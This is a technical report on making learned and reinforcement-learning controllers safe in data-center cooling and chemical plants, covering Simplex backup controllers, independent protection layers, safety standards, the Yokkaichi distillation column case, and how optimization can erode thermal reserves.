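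*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* supports its approach with a bound on how much worse a policy can perform on the plant than in the twin. Apart from a term for errors in the starting state, the loss is at most

2γ*R*_max α / (1 − γ)²,

where *R*_max is the largest possible reward in one step and α is the largest error in the twin's predicted probabilities for any state and input. For γ = 0.99, the value that Zhan and colleagues used, this is 19,800 *R*_max α. The total reward itself cannot exceed 100 *R*_max, so the bound is useless unless α is below about 0.5 percent, even in states without data. It also concerns average reward, so it would not protect a temperature limit even if α were tiny. The paper reports energy savings of up to 4.09 percent in case studies on a real data center's cooling system, without breaking service requirements.

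### Liquid cooling and the path to control

Learned control of liquid cooling is at an earlier stage. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark based on a digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer. Learned controllers adjust the cooling towers, the temperature and flow of the coolant, and the valves that divide it among groups of servers. The software forces the valve openings to add up to one, so the policy cannot violate that constraint, but server temperature appears only in the reward. Naug and colleagues also convert trained policies into decision trees, which engineers can read branch by branch. This makes the commands easier to check, but predicting their effects still requires a model of the plant.

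Jadhav and Liu take a more cautious approach to Frontier. They consider only small adjustments within fixed safety limits and estimate from past records what those adjustments would have saved. In later work on a digital twin, they favor classical gradient-based optimization because it gives the same answer every time and engineers can follow the calculation, although the answer still depends on the twin.

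| Work | Where the evidence comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Two production rooms and a test room | 14–21 percent less energy for the rooms' cooling units |
| Meta | One pilot region | 20 percent less fan energy, 4 percent less water |
| Jadhav and Liu, small adjustments | Calculations on Frontier's records | Estimated savings |
| Naug and colleagues | A digital twin of Frontier | Simulated performance |

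An operator can move a policy from simulation to control in stages. After offline tests, engineers can connect the real control hardware to a simulated plant to find communication faults and delays. Next, in *shadow mode*, the policy receives live measurements and proposes inputs while the existing controller runs the plant. Finally, the operator can give the policy control of a few units, as in the Tsinghua tests, and add more if it performs well.

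Shadow mode is safe because nobody applies the policy's proposals, so it cannot show their effects. Suppose the existing controller keeps the example hall at 24 °C while a policy in shadow mode proposes slightly less cooling every minute. Each proposal looks harmless at 24 °C, but if the policy were in control, the hall would slowly warm toward its limit. The shadow test contains no data on what the policy would do there. Only letting the policy control the real plant can provide those data, so the first hours after the handover need the most protection.

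### What a clean record proves

Suppose violations occur at a constant rate of ρ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect any other. The probability of *T* hours without a violation is then e^(−ρ*T*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 5 percent:

ρ = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*.

For 2,000 hours without a violation, the upper bound is 3/2,000 = 0.0015 violations per hour, or about 13 a year. The actual rate could be zero, but a controller averaging 13 violations a year would still have a 5 percent chance of producing the same record.

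The bound also combines hours when the policy controlled four, six and all units. The two full-control runs in the energy comparison lasted about 79 hours in total, which alone gives an upper bound of 0.038 violations per hour, or nearly one a day. During the 14-day tests in Room B, the cold aisles stayed below 25 °C under both the policy and PID, so those tests cannot show which is safer. If Meta's claim covered two full years in one hall, the bound would be 1.5 violations a year.

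Much lower rates take impractically long to confirm. A bound of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one violation in 11 years, is only the threshold of the lowest certified safety level. Confirming it would require 300,000 hours without a violation, which would take one hall 34 years. An operator could instead run 34 halls for a year, but their hours would not be independent, because halls with the same software and weather can all fail for the same reason.

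Assuming a constant rate makes a clean record look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose 5 percent of the hours in a year bring a combination of heat and load that never occurred during the tests, and the controller overheats the hall in all of them. It would cause 438 hourly violations a year, far more than the supposed upper bound of 13, despite 2,000 clean test hours. Similarly, if a chiller fails on average once every ten years, a 2,000-hour test has only about a 2 percent chance of including such a failure, so even a controller that could never cope with one would almost certainly pass.

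The record also covers only one policy on one plant. Zhan and colleagues consider it an advantage that operators can collect new data every few months and retrain. But each retraining produces a new policy, and hours of operation under the old policy count as evidence for the new one only if someone can show that the two behave similarly in the conditions that matter.

An hour-long test at full server load with one chiller switched off, and the old controller ready to take over, would reveal more about the worst case than normal operation on hundreds of mild nights. Engineers could also use the cooling capacity measured during the test to check the disturbance set assumed in a formal proof.

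## Backup controllers and independent protection

Keeping the old controller ready to take over can protect a plant without any proof about the learned controller. The learned controller can be arbitrarily complex, as long as a simpler backup can still return the plant to safety whatever the learned controller does. Engineers call the general practice *run-time assurance*, and its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*.

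### A simple controller behind a complex one

Simplex began at Carnegie Mellon University as a way to change control software safely while the system keeps running, as Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*. Lui Sha, one of these researchers, presented the more general idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, summarizes the idea as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

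Normally the plant is run by a *high-performance controller*, which does not have to be verified. The backup is a *high-assurance controller* that is simple enough to verify. A *decision module* determines which controller's commands reach the plant.

Sha's case for a simple backup uses a small model of software reliability, which Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on the 2001 paper, explains. If a program has complexity *C* and its developers spend effort *E* on it, the probability that it runs for a given time without failing is, in suitable units,

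*R* = e^(−*C*/*E*).

For complexity *C* = 1 and development effort *E* = 10, one program has a reliability of 0.90. If the developers divide the same effort among three versions that vote, the reliability drops to 0.83, because each version gets only a third of the effort. If they spend half the effort on the complex program and half on a backup with a tenth of the complexity, the probability that at least one of the two works is 0.996. These figures assume that the programs fail independently and, for the backup, that the system always switches to it when it should. Sha considered such assumptions hard to meet in practice.

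Sha's main example from industry is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha says the aircraft should always stay within conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize. He adds that one often can't tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. It is enough to know that the backup could still handle the resulting state.

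### When to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all constraints, and *recoverable* if the backup can keep the plant safe from then on. The recoverable states form a set that is invariant under the backup and smaller than the admissible set. Foo compares switching to the backup at the edge of the admissible set to braking a car just before it hits a wall.

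In the example hall, a backup that raises the cooling command by 0.1 every minute needs room for

*D*(*D* − *r*) / (2*r*) °C

of further warming, where *D* is the gap between the worst-case load and the last command, and *r* = 0.1 is the most the command can rise in a minute. A gap of 0.2 requires 0.1 °C of room, but a gap of 0.4 requires 0.6 °C. Doubling the gap therefore makes the overshoot six times as large. A failover that waits for a violation, like the one that Gamble and Gao list among Google's safeguards, leaves no room at all.

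A backup that relies on slow equipment has to take over earlier. Suppose it has to start another chiller, which takes 12 minutes to deliver cold water. If the hall is warming by 0.2 °C per minute, it gains 2.4 °C before the new chiller has any effect. To stay within a 27 °C limit, the backup therefore has to take over by 24.6 °C, when nothing appears to be wrong.

The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable set by the maximum change in the state over one time step. If the last command was 0.5, the hall is recoverable up to 26.7 °C. In the next minute, the learned controller could lower the command to 0.4, which reduces the limit to 26.4 °C, and let the air warm by 0.4 °C. The module therefore has to switch to the backup above 26.0 °C. If it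 checked only every five minutes, the learned controller could cut the command to zero between checks. The threshold would then fall to 21.2 °C, and the backup would run the hall almost all the time. Checking the command that the learned controller actually proposes, as a predictive filter does, avoids most of this loss of operating range.

For a linear plant, engineers can calculate a recoverable set as an ellipsoid

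*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1,

where *x* is the deviation from the setpoint and the matrix *P* is chosen so that the backup always reduces the left-hand side. Standard optimization software finds the largest such ellipsoid within the constraints. Foo notes that chemical processes often have no precise model, so engineers may have to determine the set by experiment. The result then depends on which conditions they tried, just as an error bound for a learned model does. Simplex needs no proof about the learned controller, but it still needs one about the plant and the disturbances while the backup is in control.

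### Choosing and checking the backup

Researchers disagree about how much of the system needs verification in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that focuses verification on the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Its example backup is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that performs a fixed roll-and-pull maneuver. Another approach can provide formal guarantees without assuming anything about the backup.

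*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation, so that even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the aircraft still provably avoided collisions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that such checks may not finish in time on a small embedded computer. Rules that engineers calculate beforehand are fast but can be very cautious. In a cooling plant, where a decision can take a minute, checking during operation seems the better option.

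Operators of cooling plants mostly use the old rule-based controller as the backup. Its years of service show that it can handle the states that arise under its own control, but not that it can recover a hall from 26.5 °C and a low cooling command if it never let that happen. Engineers could test this by letting a hall warm up under supervision and then handing it over to the old controller, first from mild states and then from warmer ones. Such tests would also give the switching threshold some basis in measurement.

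*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee requires the backup controller and the decision module to run in every control cycle, and that an operating-system crash can stop both. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs them on a separate chip from the complex controller. Its decision module checks for physical danger and also monitors the computer system for intrusions.

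### From control loops to shutdown

A backup controller is only one of several layers in a plant, and some of the others protect the equipment by stopping the service:

| Layer | What it does | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| Local control loops | Hold each measurement near its setpoint | Keep it running |
| Alarms | Call an operator | Depends on the operator |
| Backup controller | Takes over the cooling | Keeps it running, at a higher energy cost |
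| Hardwired trip on a chiller | Stops the machine when, for example, its pressure is too high | Removes cooling from the hall |
| Server throttling | Slows the processors, which then produce less heat | Slows it down |
| Server shutdown | Cuts the power to overheated servers | Ends it |

An alarm is useful only if someone has time to respond. If it sounds at 26 °C and the hall is warming by 0.2 °C per minute, the operator has five minutes to find the cause and correct it before the hall reaches 27 °C.

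A *hardwired trip* is a switch that stops a machine without any software. Process plants also have *safety instrumented systems*, which use their own sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe condition. For many chemical processes, that means shutting down. Shutdown is more complicated in a data center because stopping a chiller protects the chiller but leaves the servers without cooling. The server hall is safe when it has full cooling or when the servers produce no heat, so the operator has to decide which equipment and services to give up first.

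Throttling the servers can prevent overheating when no cooling controller can. If a stuck valve limits the cooling in the example hall to 0.7 °C per minute, neither the learned controller nor its backup can stop the warming under the worst-case load of 0.8 °C per minute. Throttling the servers to cut their heat by an eighth, to 0.7 °C per minute, stops it. The hall then stays within its temperature limit, but customers get slower computing, which a temperature guarantee would not cover.

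### What independence requires

Two layers multiply their protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a controller lets a server hall get dangerously hot once every ten years, and a shutdown system fails in one of every hundred such events. If the failures are independent, the servers overheat once in a thousand years. Now suppose that one in ten of the controller's failures happens because a temperature sensor reads too low, and that the shutdown system uses the same sensor. The shutdown system then fails in all of those cases, and the servers overheat about once in 90 years.

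Protection needs its own sensors, logic and actuators. Even a backup with perfect software fails if it relies on the same stuck valve as the main controller. Separate parts can also share a weakness. Two sensors of the same type can drift the same way, and two programs can contain the same wrong assumption about the worst-case load.

Sha's requirements are similar. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller. The simple controller must also run on time and keep working despite every fault the designers have planned for. Google's arrangement meets part of this standard, since the local control system checks commands from the cloud. Gamble and Gao do not mention separate sensors for that check.

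### The distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented example from the chemical industry is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. It belonged to JSR until April 2022, when JSR's synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the controller.

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Steam and a varying supply of waste heat from other processes heat the column. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. Ordinary feedback loops and more advanced automatic control had not managed the task, which is why ENEOS chose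 it. The company left its well-functioning loops alone.

The reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on a simulator and needed about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president. Engineers then compared its commands with past and live data. For six months, operators reviewed its proposals and entered the ones they accepted by hand. This stage gives more information than shadow mode because the plant responds to the accepted proposals, but it doesn't show how the plant would have responded to the rejected ones.

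The controller moved the two valves itself for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, when the run ended for scheduled maintenance. The companies had set 30 days as the criterion for success. Yokogawa (2022) reports that basically no human intervention was necessary and that all the product was good enough to ship. The trial resumed after the maintenance, and outdoor temperatures varied by 40 °C over about a year. ENEOS agreed to adopt the controller officially in March 2023.

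Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the column's total steam use may have fallen by much less. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the controller operates within 5 percent of the target level and that they would like to reach 2 percent.

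An ENEOS manager said at Yokogawa's 2026 users conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", Control Global reports. ENEOS kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks active. (An *interlock* prevents an operation unless certain conditions hold.) Fixed rules limited what the learned controller could do, and operators could stop it at any time. The companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. Yokogawa's production control system also works with emergency shutoff devices and fire protection.

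This is a sensible design, but it isn't quite Simplex. The old control system had never been able to run these two valves automatically, so the backup was an operator controlling them manually. No published rule sets how far the level may drift before the operator has to take over. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who waits for permission may take over too late. Operators may also be out of practice after more than four years of automatic operation.

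The accounts leave some doubt about how long any one version ran. Yokogawa wrote in 2023 that the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the maintenance shutdown. It later wrote that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the model changed, the 840 hours are weaker evidence for the version that ENEOS adopted.

By 2026, the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to the ENEOS manager. If this is accurate and the system did not change during that time, four years without a failure would put the failure rate below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95 percent confidence, or less than one failure a year. The published accounts do not give the number of alarms or interlock activations during those years, so readers cannot tell how often the other layers had to act.

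### What the standards require

The main international standard for *functional safety*, meaning safety that depends on a system working correctly, is IEC 61508. A related standard, IEC 61511, covers the process industries. Both grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL):

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
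| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that a plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency trip, and the last column to functions that act more often or all the time. Even the optimistic bound for the Yokkaichi controller is about nine times too high for SIL 1. For certification, the standards also regulate how engineers specify, design, test and change a safety function. It would be very hard to meet these requirements with a network that retrains every day.

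The learned controller does not need a safety integrity level (SIL) if something else provides the protection. Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. If the controller fails at that rate and the plant may suffer a certain accident at most once in 10,000 years, the protection may fail on no more than about one in 880 demands, which falls within SIL 2. But if the learned controller endangered the plant once a month, the same protection would let the accident happen about once in 73 years. Independent protection therefore makes a proof about the learned controller unnecessary only if engineers can still limit how often the controller endangers the plant.

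These standards mainly address harm to people and the environment. An overheated server hall usually threatens equipment and service, so its operator may not have to assign the temperature shutdown a SIL. The same calculation would still help the operator decide how reliable that shutdown should be.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses AI more directly. It discusses AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Simplex and the Yokkaichi column are examples of conventional protection around AI control. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements that a plant could be certified against.

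### Guidance and law

Japan's guidance for this kind of plant, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), is in its second edition. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the new edition clarifies how assessing the AI relates to traditional methods of risk analysis, which search systematically for deviations and component failures. A manager from Yokogawa and one from the company that owned the column had worked together on the committee behind the guidelines, so the column is a good example of what the guidelines recommend but not an independent test of them.

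Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, issued joint guidance on December 3, 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computer systems that control physical equipment, and its definition includes building management systems. It asks operators to

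- provide a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when performance or safety falls too low;
- add the ways in which the AI can fail to existing safety procedures and incident plans.

The guidance also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This is difficult to apply to a cooling controller that makes 288 decisions a day, as Google's operators found with the controller's earlier recommendations. A more practical option in the guidance is to require human intervention when a safety threshold or a separate sensor indicates trouble. But in a plant that needs cooling within minutes, an automatic backup would still have to act first.

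CISA also warns that operators can lose the skills they need when the AI fails, which applies directly to a plant whose backup is manual control. The agencies prefer that plants send data out of their networks without giving outside systems permanent access. A cloud controller that sends commands every five minutes needs an inbound path with its own protection. In their guidance, all of which is voluntary, the agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

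The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's examples of safety components include systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centers. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

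The Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A cooling optimizer might therefore qualify, even if it is only meant to save energy, if its failure could by itself destroy equipment. An operator with separate sensors, logic and shutdown equipment would have a stronger argument that its optimizer is not a safety component.

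## Does protection survive optimization?

Suppose an operator lets a learned optimizer run a plant that also has a safety filter and a backup controller. The argument that the plant remains protected has six premises:

1. The disturbance set contains every disturbance that will occur.
2. The sensors report the state of the plant to within a known error.
3. The equipment keeps the capacity that the proof assumes.
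4. The listed constraints include everything that matters.
5. The backup can bring the plant to safety from every state the optimizer prefers.
6. The backup acts in time.

If all six premises are true, the plant stays within its limits whatever the optimizer proposes. The main attraction of this argument is that no premise requires the learned policy to perform well. But an optimizer changes how the plant runs, so a premise that was true under the old rules may become false, or may cause more harm when it is false.

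The example hall is a useful test case just after the filter returns a command of 0.45. The air is at 26.2 °C, and the worst-case load of 0.8 °C per minute would take it to exactly 27.0 °C.

### A load outside the disturbance set

If the worst load is really 0.9 °C per minute, the command of 0.45 is too low. Even if the command then rises as fast as it can, the air warms by 0.45 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.25 °C and reaches 27.45 °C. The error shows up after one minute, when the air is at 26.65 °C, above the proof's upper bound of 26.55 °C. By then no cooling command can prevent the violation. Slowing the servers until they produce only 0.75 °C per minute would still prevent it, with the air peaking at 26.95 °C.

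One reply is that circuit breakers cap the heat load by limiting how much power the servers can draw. If the breakers allow a load of 0.9, the filter should plan for 0.9. It would then have returned 0.55, and under a steady load of 0.5, an optimizer that always requests less cooling would let the hall settle at 26.0 °C instead of 26.4 °C. This would give up some of the energy saving but make the premise much safer.

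Weather has no hard limit like the one a circuit breaker puts on electrical load, and a disturbance set rarely includes human actions such as leaving a valve closed after maintenance. An optimizer leaves less margin for such events, though it doesn't make them more likely. If the old controller had kept the hall at 24 °C, the same five minutes of warming would have brought it to 25.25 °C.

### A sensor that sticks

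Schoellig and colleagues write a measurement as *y*ₖ = *h*(*x*ₖ, *v*ₖ), where *v* is the measurement noise. A worst-case proof requires a bound on *v*. Sensors in the Trane trials disagreed by 2 °F, so the bound may have to be that large.

A stuck sensor's error can exceed any bound. Suppose the hall's only thermometer sticks at 26.2 °C while the policy calls for less cooling every minute. The filter returns the same cooling value, 0.45, each time. Under a load of 0.8, the air warms by 0.35 °C per minute and reaches 29.7 °C after ten minutes, even though the filter's calculations are all correct for the reading it received.

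A second thermometer would reveal the fault. The servers' power meters would too, because the temperature can't stay constant at a load of 0.8 and a command of 0.45. A learned model could help, since it predicts what each sensor should read, but only if it hasn't already been retrained on the faulty readings.

### A chiller that fails

Suppose a chiller fails just after the filter has returned 0.45, and the remaining equipment can deliver at most 0.7. Under the worst load, the air reaches 26.95 °C after three minutes and then keeps warming by 0.1 °C per minute. It passes the 27 °C limit three and a half minutes after the failure and 33 °C after about an hour. As with a stuck water valve, only shedding load can stop the warming, and the operator has those three and a half minutes to reduce the load to 0.7 and stay within the limit.

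An Amazon data center in northern Virginia overheated in May 2026. According to CNA's *Amazon reports cloud outage at North Virginia data center*, the company's cloud unit shifted traffic for most services away from the affected zone, while adding cooling capacity took longer than it had expected.

Spare equipment can restore the guarantee if the proof assumes only the capacity that remains after a failure. The example hall has a full capacity of 1.0 and a worst load of 0.8, so it can lose 0.2 and still carry that load. It could lose one of five equal chillers, but losing one of two would leave only 0.5. The filter would also have to allow for the warming before the other chillers replace the lost capacity. Spare chillers help much less when the fault is in something they all share, such as the cooling towers.

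### A constraint that nobody listed

Jadhav and Liu accept a hypothetical adjustment to Frontier's cooling if it passes five checks:

- The PUE does not fall below 1.
- The coolant still removes a required share of the original heat.
- The coolant still warms by a minimum amount in each loop.
- No flow falls below 90 percent of its original value.
- The supply temperature stays under a cap.

These checks are sensible, but none covers how long the computer could run if a pump or tower failed. They also don't cap the return temperature, which the calculation keeps at its recorded value. In the real plant, the computer would still produce the same heat, so a 10 percent cut in flow would increase the temperature rise across a loop from 10 °C to 11.1 °C.

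The reward can leave out reserve too. In the benchmark by Naug and colleagues, the reward for the simulated cooling towers' controllers depends only on the towers' power use. Other controllers manage the servers' temperature, so the tower controllers earn no reward for keeping the water colder than it needs to be.

An engineer can write reserve as a constraint. If the example hall has to survive *t* minutes without any cooling, its temperature must satisfy

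*T* + 0.8*t* ≤ 27.

For two minutes, the limit is 25.4 °C. The optimizer will then satisfy it like any other constraint, but somebody has to think of the failure first. An overcooled hall has reserve even if nobody planned it, and an optimizer will use up any such reserve that takes energy to maintain and is not protected by a listed constraint.

### A backup that used to work

The filter returned 0.45 because a backup that raises the command by 0.1 per minute could still keep the hall safe. Suppose the real backup is the old controller, which raises it by only 0.05 per minute. If it takes over after the 0.45 command, the air warms by 1.4 °C before the cooling matches the worst load. Starting from 24 °C, where the old controller used to keep the hall, the air reaches a harmless 25.4 °C, but starting from 26.2 °C it reaches 27.6 °C.

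The remedy is to give the filter the backup's actual behavior. The filter would then have returned about 0.54, and the optimizer would have had less freedom. This premise seems the easiest to make true, because the operator can both calculate and test it. But the operator has to repeat the test whenever retraining moves the plant to warmer states.

### Time to overheating

If a hall loses all its cooling, its average temperature rises at a rate of

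*P* / *C*,

where *P* is the power of the servers and *C* is the heat capacity of everything that warms up with them. *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure* uses an energy balance of this kind alongside measurements from two chiller-pump failures. A cabinet that draws 5 kW would heat 10 cubic meters of air by 10 °C in 24 seconds. Real halls usually last longer, because servers, cabinets and walls also absorb heat.

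Published times vary widely. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures*, a vendor's blog post, gives figures from a Dell paper and a study that Kishor Khankari reported. The trade magazine Mission Critical describes a study by Opengate Data Systems, and TechTarget gives a rough figure for dense halls. *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (Latif, 2021) describes a real cooling failure at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where software shut down the computers automatically.

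| Air-cooled hall | Time before overheating or shutdown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 350 watts per square foot, fans stopped | 10 seconds | Upsite |
| 350 watts per square foot, fans on battery power | 5 minutes | Upsite |
| 2.5 kW per cabinet, supply air at 24 °C | 1 minute 15 seconds | Upsite |
| 2.5 kW per cabinet, supply air at 18 °C | 3 minutes 15 seconds | Upsite |
| 1.5 kW per cabinet | Well over 5 minutes | Upsite |
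| 5 kW per cabinet, power outage | Within 3 minutes | Mission Critical |
| High density | Possibly less than a minute | TechTarget |
| Brookhaven, chilled-water failure | About 2 hours | Latif |

The studies use different temperature limits and assumptions, so their times are not directly comparable. Still, keeping the fans running made a very large difference in the Dell paper, probably because moving air carries heat to the room's cold surfaces.

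Dense liquid-cooled racks can have even less time. Suppose a rack draws 120 kW and shares its heat with 150 kg of water. If the pumps keep running but the loop can no longer remove heat, the water warms by 10 °C in 52 seconds. A tank with another 1,000 kg would extend this to almost seven minutes. If the pumps stop, the only water still absorbing heat is next to the processors. Five kilograms would warm by 10 °C in less than two seconds, not counting the heat that the metal absorbs, so the processors would have to slow down or switch off by themselves.

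Restarting a cooling plant takes much longer. ACHR News published a model of a restart after a power failure, using conservative assumptions. Pumps and fans had power again after 20 seconds and the chillers after 45, but full cooling took eight and a half minutes to return. Without cooling for that long, the example hall would warm by 6.8 °C under its worst load, so it would have to start at 20.2 °C or below to stay within its temperature limit. If it started at 26.4 °C, where an optimizer with the original filter might leave it, it would reach the limit in 45 seconds.

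Batteries for the fans and pumps, stored chilled water and automatic load shedding can bridge such a gap, but no controller can do so just by choosing better commands. Operators can also check in advance how long the storage will last. The engineering consultancy Cundall compared its simulation of thermal stores with a live power-loss test and reports that the water temperatures agreed to within 0.2 °C.

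### Highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that optimizing a system for high performance despite expected disturbances makes it robust to those disturbances but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. This is a general reason to worry about very well-tuned plants.

Their model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. A spark lands on one cell, and if there is a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is

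*Y* = ρ − ⟨*f*⟩,

where ρ is the share of cells with trees and ⟨*f*⟩ is the average share that burns. In a dense forest planted at random, most trees are connected, so one spark can destroy nearly everything. An algorithm that places each new tree where it raises the expected yield most can reach a yield above 0.9. It leaves lines of empty cells as firebreaks, concentrated where sparks are likely, and lets large unbroken blocks grow where sparks are rare. One tree in the wrong place can then carry a fire across a firebreak. If sparks start to fall evenly, the probability of a fire grows in proportion to its size.

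The effect is easy to calculate for an invented row of 100 plots that nine firebreaks divide into ten blocks. Suppose 90 percent of the sparks fall on the ten plots next to a road.

| Layout | Average plots burnt | Largest fire | Average if sparks fall evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five blocks of 2 by the road, five of 18 elsewhere | 3.6 | 18 | 16.4 |
| Four blocks of 2 or 3 by the road, six of 15 elsewhere | 3.8 | 15 | 13.8 |
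| Ten equal blocks of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The layout with the lowest average loss becomes the worst of the three when the sparks move. The other uneven layout loses slightly more on average but limits the largest fire. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) shows more generally that a risk-averse engineer who accepts somewhat lower average performance can make disasters rare.

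A controller with a worst-case guarantee must stay within its limit for every disturbance in the set, however rare, whereas the forest's designer accepts a large fire if it is unlikely enough. The controller is therefore fragile only to disturbances outside the set. In the example hall, a load of 0.8 can occur every day without harm, but a load of 0.9 breaks the limit the first time it occurs at the wrong moment.

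Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest does not realistically represent any specific system, but some later work finds a similar tradeoff elsewhere. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, show that networks with linear dynamics cannot have the best robustness and the best performance at once. However, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided the forest among several owners who each optimized their own part. With an intermediate number of owners, the forest was robust to the expected lightning without being very fragile to changes in it. This is only weak support for using several independent optimizers in a large facility, because forest owners have little in common with chiller controllers.

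### Setpoints, running machines and stored cold

Warmer setpoints reduce the reserve. In the study Khankari reported, raising the supply air temperature from 18 to 24 °C cut the time to overheating from 195 to 75 seconds. If the air had warmed at a steady rate, the time would have fallen by a third at most for either of the study's limits, 35 and 46 °C. The larger drop suggests that the air warms quickly at first and more slowly later, so a cool start may give operators more time than the difference in degrees implies.

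Running fewer machines can have a similar effect. Suppose the example hall has two chillers that can each deliver 0.5, and the load is 0.4. An optimizer may save energy by running only one. If that one fails and the other takes four and a half minutes to start, as the standby chiller did in the restart that ACHR News describes, the hall warms by 1.8 °C. If both were each running at 0.2 when one failed, the other could reach 0.4 within two minutes, and the hall would warm by only 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 °C.

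An optimizer can also use stored cold to save money, by chilling a tank of water when electricity is cheap and drawing on it when electricity is expensive. The tank may then be almost empty if a chiller fails at the end of an expensive afternoon. Operators can prevent this by setting a minimum charge, but they have to remember to add another constraint.

People reduce reserves even without learned controllers. A white paper on the Sustainability Matters site lists smaller cooling capacity, denser racks, air containment and warmer supply air as industry trends that make planning for power outages more critical. Any of these can shorten the time to overheating, even when a simple feedback loop controls the hall.

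Optimization can also make a plant safer. Because fan power grows with the cube of speed, two fans at half speed use a quarter as much power as one at full speed. Running more fans at lower speed therefore saves energy and leaves each fan with spare capacity. Jadhav and Liu found that one of Frontier's three coolant loops carried most of the heat. They consider moving some of that heat to the other two loops, which would give the busiest loop more spare capacity.

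A model of normal operation can also help find faults. If a pump starts to fail or a heat exchanger gets dirty, the plant may use more energy than the model predicts long before any temperature nears its limit. Jadhav and Liu's method flags periods of excess energy use, although it cannot distinguish small faults from its own errors. Naug and colleagues propose a software agent that looks for anomalies and predicts failures. But a good controller can also hide a fault. If a coil slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve further and the temperature stays normal, so operators have to watch the commands as well as the temperatures.

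Optimizing a cooling plant therefore does not always seem to make it fragile. Fan optimization may increase reserve, while higher setpoints reduce it. An operator can find out which effect is larger by calculating the time to overheating before and after the optimizer takes over.

### The Aurora failure

In November 2025, a cooling failure at CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. As far as published accounts show, no learned controller was involved.

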